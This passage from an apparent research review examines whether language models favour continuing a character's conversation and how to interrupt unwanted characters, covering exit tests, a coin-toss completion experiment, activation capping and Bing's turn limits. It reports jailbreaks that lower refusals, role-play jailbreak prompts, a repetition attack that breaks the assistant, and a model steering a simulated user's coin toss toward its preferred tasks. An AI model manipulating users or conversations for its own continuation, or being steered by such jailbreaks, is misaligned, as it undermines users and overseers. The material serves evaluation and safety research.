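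These rates are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from ChatGPT, and Ensign and colleagues found that another model's words in the context could raise the rate up to fourfold, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. The direct question also produced an estimated 22% false positives. Allowing for both, they put the real rate between 0.06% and 7%.

The order of the options affected answers to the direct question, and the method affected which conversations a model left. A single exit rate is therefore a poor measure of a character's wishes. An investigator should use at least two methods, reverse the order of the options, and give the model a transcript containing its own replies.

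A low rate of leaving doesn't show that the character wants to stay either. Training conversations seldom include an assistant that leaves, so a network may rarely predict leaving even when the character wants to. Tests should compare a character who wants to leave with one who wants to stay, giving both the same exit and the same user messages. A network biased toward continuation would keep the character who wants to leave in the conversation more often than a faithful portrayal would.

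Ensign and colleagues also found that some models leave when a user asks them to play a role or move between several roles. They suggest that this happens because role-play often accompanies jailbreaks, so models may treat it as a sign of one. The default assistant might instead seem to be protecting itself from replacement, but leaving ends its own part in the conversation too. Some models also leave in response to rumours that they are about to be shut down, which a character that wanted as much further text as possible would be unlikely to do.

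Jailbreaking two Qwen models lowered their refusal rate but tended to raise how often they left the conversation. The researchers estimated that a jailbroken model would comply with a harmful request but still choose to leave in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. If so, a character can keep behaving the same way without favouring more conversation.

A model that leaves by using a tool or a set phrase may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would have complied. They instead estimated how often it would both leave and comply by multiplying the chance that it complies with a prompt when it has no exit by the chance that it leaves when it has one. This assumes that the two are independent for each prompt. If the model tends to leave on the same runs where it would have refused, the estimate is too high.

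Most of the paper's other tests used conversations with at most two or three user messages. Ensign and colleagues note that characters may drift over longer conversations and develop different preferences about leaving. Few of these results therefore apply to a character that has been speaking for 50 turns.

Exit rates from commercial products are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the models may end a chat in the consumer product only when the user asks or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect the user, and not when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. A low exit rate would therefore mainly show that the models follow these instructions. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so ending the chat doesn't necessarily end the character.

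### Removing the character's lines

If a character comes back after the investigator removes its earlier lines, that alone doesn't show that it restored itself. In the therapy interviews by Khadangi and colleagues, the models described the same themes in fresh conversations, where the character had no earlier lines to restore, so the setup message or a standing tendency in the models was enough to produce those themes.

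In a stronger version, the investigator tells the engineer in advance that his lines will disappear before the next turn, and lets him write a short note that the network will still receive. In the control condition, the cook's lines will disappear instead, and the engineer writes the note on the cook's behalf. If the engineer gives more instructions for recreating his own manner than for recreating the cook's, something favours his continuation over the cook's.

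The note is also written in character, so any faithful portrayal of a vain or frightened engineer would include such instructions. And an assistant asked to summarise a conversation may describe the tone only because it is useful. The investigator should therefore ask for the facts needed to repair the ferry and strictly limit the note's length. Instructions about the engineer's personality would then take space from those facts, and an engineer who wants to be forgotten should leave them out.

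Repetition can remove a character even when its words remain in the text. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 finding by Nasr and colleagues, who asked an AI assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times. The output eventually degenerated into text resembling pretraining data. A helpful person would not respond this way, and Marks and colleagues interpret this as the assistant character breaking down.

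In this case the assistant's own lines filled the context but didn't preserve the assistant. This makes sense if the lines serve as evidence about the speaker, because a page of "company" contains very little information about who is speaking. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the unusual text made the network's predictions unreliable.

If the network strongly preferred to keep the assistant going, we would expect it to stop repeating before the breakdown. But it may have had no way to foresee the breakdown, and the system is several years old, so its failure to stop is evidence only against a strong goal that is competently pursued. An investigator could address the first problem by telling the model what the repetition will do, and comparing its behaviour with a condition in which the repetition will disrupt a different system.

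The assistant can also be absent from the start. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, like an unfilled field in a program, it continued with many lines of Python code. The output contained no attempt to bring the assistant back. The network apparently treated the message as part of a code file, as Opus 4.6 did with the bare request for a poem.

### Writing the other speaker's turn

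A character doesn't control what the user writes. If a model writes the user's turns and this simulated user keeps making choices that suit the character, the cause must be something other than the model writing in the character's voice.

The coin-toss experiment is the best existing evidence of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message so that the coin toss selected a task the model likes. In one version, heads meant a probability question about two dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, then ran every pair again with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 versions.

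Swapping the sides matters because people write "heads" more readily than "tails". Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 60% when heads leads to the preferred task, and still gives it 52% when tails does. The preferred task then has a probability of 60% in one case and 48% in the other, an average of only 54%. Sonnet 4.5's preference held across the full set of versions but was largely absent from its base model, so post-training must have introduced most of it.

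Post-training affects text outside the assistant's turn in another way. Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document headed as instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, and the model always changed the subject. Both results show that the assistant's dispositions can affect text that isn't in its own voice, but neither involves a wish to continue.

The same method could test for such a wish. The investigator would let the coin decide whether the conversation continues or ends, and compare this with a coin that decides the same for somebody else's conversation. The tasks should be equally pleasant either way. Running the test with a character who has said he wants to stop would also help. If the coin then tends to end the conversation, the character's traits have probably spread to the user's words. If it still tends to prolong the conversation, and does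 so more than in the control, the result is much harder to explain without some preference in the network.

Researchers must also run the test on the base model, because stories tend to go on, and a user who announces a coin toss may usually report the result that leads to more conversation. Only an increase over the base model would suggest that post-training had added something.

Free-form user turns are harder to interpret because models often write them badly. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. They used a judge model to classify whether the message was a genuine reaction to the answer. When the program always picked the most likely token, most models rarely wrote a genuine reaction. Instead, they repeated the original question, continued as the assistant or produced planning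 notes.

If the assistant's manner continues into the user's turn, the model may only be poor at voicing users, but an investigator could easily mistake this for a character with the goal of taking over the conversation. As a control, the investigator can have the model write the user's turn after answers by several different characters. If the model slips into the default assistant's voice every time, the character under study isn't causing the slip.

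Sampling temperature also makes a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B on school maths problems, the share of genuine reactions rose from 0% when the model always picked the most likely token to 22% at higher temperatures. On a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 1.5% to 35.9%. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, stayed at 0.1% on the maths problems even at temperature 1. Larger models were not reliably better at the task, even within the Qwen family.

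Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret genuine reactions as a sign of "interaction awareness", meaning that training has shaped the model to anticipate how a user would react. Two of their checks support a link between these reactions and the preceding answer. When they cut off the end of an answer, genuine reactions became more common on the maths problems, and one model wrote a request to complete the answer. When they added a question such as "What do you think?" to a poem, the simulated user complained that the poem was too short.

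Their low rates may understate what the models have learned, however. Someone who has received the correct answer to a maths problem has little reason to discuss it and may well send a new problem, which the scoring counts as a failure. It would be better to test self-continuation on conversations in which people naturally reply, with sampling at temperature 1.

Training a model to hold better conversations can also improve the user turns it writes. After Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to collaborate over several turns, it wrote more genuine user reactions, even though the training targeted only the assistant's replies. A model that has learned to choose lines for their effect on a conversation may thus learn something about how users respond. It would need that knowledge to steer a user deliberately, but the knowledge also makes it better at helping.

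The network may also write a plausible reaction after the assistant has finished without having anticipated it while choosing the assistant's words. To test for anticipation, an investigator needs access to the network's activations. They could record the activations just before the engineer speaks, when the passenger hasn't replied yet, and train a classifier on them to predict whether the passenger will stay. The classifier has to do better than a prediction from the earlier text alone, since a bored passenger is likely to leave whatever the engineer says.

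Successful prediction wouldn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, the investigator would change the activations along the direction the classifier found and see whether the engineer chooses a different line. The control is a change of the same size along a direction that predicts something irrelevant to his continuation, such as whether the passenger will mention the weather. If only the first change affects his choice, the network probably takes the passenger's departure into account. It might do so only to write a man who thinks ahead, so the investigator must repeat the test with the engineer who wants to be left alone. A neutral network would use the prediction to help him drive the passenger away.

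## Interrupting an unwanted character

To stop the ferry engineer from being rude, someone can edit the network's input text, adjust its activations, retrain it or limit how people use the product. Editing the text is easiest and is the right choice when the character depends on its earlier lines. Adjusting activations or retraining makes sense for developers who see the same character in many conversations. Product limits suit companies that can't predict which conversations will go wrong.

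### Removing lines or adding a reminder

Starting a new conversation removes all of the character's lines. This works well if nothing in the old conversation is worth keeping, but a memory feature or a determined user can carry the character's text across. Deleting or replacing only the character's lines preserves the user's side. If the task depends on what the character said, a summary can keep the information and drop most of the character's manner. Summaries don't do this reliably, though. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, hardly changed the models' looser manner.

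Clearer speaker labels like those of Luo and Laban may be enough to correct a model that has slipped into its partner's role. The labels were less reliable against gradual drift. In DeepSeek, for instance, the simulated client's stated motivations drifted about as much with the labels as without them.

Restating the instruction is easier still, but it leaves the character's lines in place. Suppose the surly engineer starts with a probability of 2% and speaks three rude lines, each multiplying his odds by 16. The operator then adds a reminder to be courteous, which divides the odds by 50.

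| Edit (invented numbers) | Log odds of the surly engineer | Probability | Probability after one more rude line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Reminder added | 0.51 | 63% | 96% |
| Three rude lines deleted | −3.89 | 2% | 25% |
| Both | −7.80 | 0.04% | 0.6% |

The reminder adds evidence for the courteous engineer, but the three rude lines still count against him. Deleting the rude lines removes their evidence and returns the odds to their starting point, however many there were. After six rude lines, the same reminder would leave the probability of the surly engineer above 99.9%, while deletion would still bring it down to 2%. A reminder works better than deletion only if it outweighs all the rude lines together. This can happen early in a conversation, or when the lines overlap so much that together they provide little evidence.

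A temporary reminder has even less effect. If it disappears after producing one courteous reply, that reply is the only evidence it leaves, and the probability of the surly engineer returns to 95%.

### When to remind and what to write

Leins and colleagues used temporary reminders to keep their simulated student with ADHD from fading. They added each reminder to the model's input for the student's next reply, then removed it. In some conversations, reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, they came whenever the symptom rating, on a scale from 0 to 54, had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder was either the full character description or two sentences telling the model to remember it.

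Another version used a separate monitor model. The monitor compared the student's current rating on each of 18 symptoms with the first rating, read the last four messages and wrote a short instruction about what to correct. The students ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models.

| Reminder | Average rating at turn 4 | Average rating at turn 28 | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
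|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after a change in rating | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after a change in rating | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after a change in rating | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when reminders could first have an effect. Without reminders, the student lost 20 points in total, about 8 of them by turn 8. This early loss is why the rating still dropped noticeably in the best condition.

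Waiting for the rating to change before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It also took more general reminders, typically four or five per conversation compared with three. The full description did somewhat better than the two sentences. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points across intervals without a reminder and hardly changed across those with one. The steep early decline exaggerates this contrast, but the contrast fits the idea that a temporary reminder affects one reply while the rest of the conversation keeps influencing later ones.

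The 87% figure is uncertain because the monitor worked from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to score the result. The monitor may have taught the student to show the listed symptoms without otherwise improving the portrayal. Leins and colleagues also did not test specific instructions on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full description at regular intervals is therefore a sensible default, and a specific instruction is worth the extra work when the operator can measure the unwanted behaviour well.

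A reminder may also help for reasons unrelated to its content. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a format. Compliance with other strict formats rose by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well. Leins and colleagues compared their reminders with no message, so some of the benefit they found could also be unrelated to what the reminders said.

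### Capping the activations

Activation capping leaves the text alone and stops the network's activations from moving too far from the default assistant. Lu and colleagues apply it along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from the average of many other roles. At a given layer of the network, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The calculation has three steps:

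1. Compute ⟨h, v⟩, the activation's position along the axis.
2. Subtract τ. A negative result means that the activation is too far from the assistant.
3. If the result is negative, move the activation towards the assistant by the missing amount. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

With τ = 5, an activation at position 2 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays at 7. An ordinary steering vector would push both by the same amount. Capping should therefore interfere less with replies that are already typical of the assistant.

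Lu and colleagues tried several percentiles of the positions of 912,000 sampled replies as the minimum. They chose the 25th, which they say is close to the assistant's average. This is puzzling, because nearly all of those replies came from role prompts, and most roles should score below the assistant. They may have counted percentiles from the assistant's end of the axis. Anyone repeating the work can check this against the assistant's own replies before setting τ.

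Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later part of the network. These settings cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests.

The 60% reduction is relative. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied, so the reduction would leave roughly 26% to 35%. The same requests without a jailbreak produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time, so capping weakened the characters considerably but was far from eliminating them.

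Holding the model near its default assistant barely changed its scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. None of the tests asked for fiction or role-play, where the method is most likely to do damage.

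The researchers also replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen hedged its claims about its own consciousness, and Llama treated the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. The replays kept the original user messages, so they can't show how a user would have reacted to the better replies.

Capping is a good choice for a developer who controls the network, wants the default assistant and is dealing with characters whose activations are far from the assistant's. It can't remove a harmful character with activations similar to the assistant's. Even when capping suppresses a character, that character's lines stay in the context, so it may return once capping stops, although the replies written during capping are evidence that the assistant is speaking. Lu and colleagues tested only open models without reasoning and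 describe using the method in a real product as an unsolved problem.

### Training a character to last

Training changes how the network responds to any conversation, so it suits a problem that recurs across conversations. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. The unwanted character was the cheerful assistant. They mention simulated patients with depression who seem cured after a single turn. Reminding the model at every step and discarding out-of-character replies had not solved the problem.

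A judge model scored each reply as consistent (1) or inconsistent (0), in three ways. It checked the reply against the character's description, checked it against the character's earlier replies, and asked whether the conversation so far still implied the right answers to questions about the character. The second score for reply rₜ is

min J(rᵢ, rₜ), taken over all earlier replies rᵢ

where J is the judge's verdict, so contradicting any one earlier reply brings the score to zero. Reinforcement learning with such scores as rewards reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A judge model supplied both the rewards and the final score, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts, though the researchers did check their measures against human ratings.

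Fine-tuning on recorded speech can also help. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated participants in civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker was in early and late turns. Fine-tuning reduced the average change between them from 0.128 to 0.080 and made the speakers steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one set of proceedings, recognisability fell by 0.448 and 0.383 with two versions of a prompted GPT model, while it rose by 0.127 with one fine-tuned version and fell by 0.034 with the other.

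Speakers in the fine-tuned simulations often became more recognisable as the meeting went on. *Point of Order* attributes this to the growing transcript, which came to resemble the training text. If so, the generated text helped to maintain the characters, a useful form of self-continuation. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) instead trains the model's internal state directly. At every turn, it pulls the state towards the reply the character should give and pushes it away from incorrect alternatives.

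Stability protects a good character but also makes a bad one hard to remove. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its earlier replies should make it more likely to stay rude after an accidental rude line. If training adds up the rewards over a whole conversation, it may also favour lines that make it easier to stay consistent later. Rewarding agreement with the character's description is safer, because a reply that returns to that character earns the full reward even after a rude line. Training for recovery, which teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, goes further by rewarding the model for departing from the earlier text.

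Reminders and capping can both preserve a flawed character. Leins and colleagues used the student's first ratings as the target for their specific instructions, and they warn that a method like theirs can preserve a portrayal that was wrong from the start. Capping similarly holds a model near whatever default assistant post-training produced, so if that assistant is manipulative, capping will help keep it manipulative.

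### Limits on conversation length

The best-known product limit is the one Microsoft placed on Bing conversations in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in an unintended tone. Microsoft suggested that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* adds that people had been reporting odd and even disturbing behaviour.

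Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per chat and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that very long chats "can confuse the underlying chat model". The post said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

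Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a counter below each reply. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) listed the limit as its remedy for "conversational drift". By June, users could have 30 turns per chat and 300 per day, according to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

A turn limit that clears the context automatically deletes the evidence for a character before much of it can build up, even if nobody has noticed the character. In the earlier example with discounted evidence, which used invented numbers, a character reached 16% after 5 fitting lines and 50% after 15. The resemblance to Microsoft's numbers is a coincidence, but the example shows how a short limit could help even if nobody knows why the character appears. Microsoft's announcements gave no rates of unwanted replies before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.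 A five-turn limit also can't stop a character that appears in the first reply.

Such a short limit would make many current products useless, since coding agents work through hundreds of steps in one session. Developers have added measures that still allow most long conversations. Coding software summarises old turns, Anthropic has let some Claude models end abusive chats, and OpenAI has announced updates for risks that emerge gradually. The last two depend on recognising the problem in time, which a fixed limit doesn't require.

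### Judging whether an intervention worked

The investigator should repeat the measurement that revealed the character, using the same prompts, sampling settings and blind judge. The investigator shouldn't expect clearing the conversation to bring the engineer's rudeness below 30%, the rate found earlier with only the system prompt and the last question. If a reminder brings it down to 10%, the reminder is also overriding the system prompt's description of a short-tempered man. A control message of the same length on another subject would show how much of the change comes from the interruption itself.

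A second measure should be independent of the correction. For example, if a monitor used a list of rude phrases to write its instructions, people could rate the engineer's general manner, because he may have switched to rude phrases that aren't on the list.

The character may also return after a good first reply, so the investigator can measure again 5, 20 and 50 turns later, once any reminders or capping have stopped. Some copies of the conversation should continue with a neutral user, and others with a user who behaves as the original one did. If the engineer stays courteous with the neutral user but not with the other, the intervention has removed the influence of his earlier lines without making him more resistant to provocation.

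Wanted characters need a separate test, because a model that answers everything as a bland assistant would pass all the other tests. The investigator can ask for a villain in a short story, a sulky teenager for a teacher to practise on and a ship's engineer who is meant to be rude, then compare the portrayals with those from before the intervention. One case study by Lu and colleagues is mildly encouraging, because Qwen with capping would still play an information broker but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

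After training or capping, it also helps to test whether the more stable model is harder to correct. The investigator can use planted lines to give the model a mildly unpleasant character, then measure how many ordinary user turns, or how strong a reminder, it takes to bring the assistant back. If it takes more turns or a stronger reminder than it did before the intervention, the model has become harder to correct.
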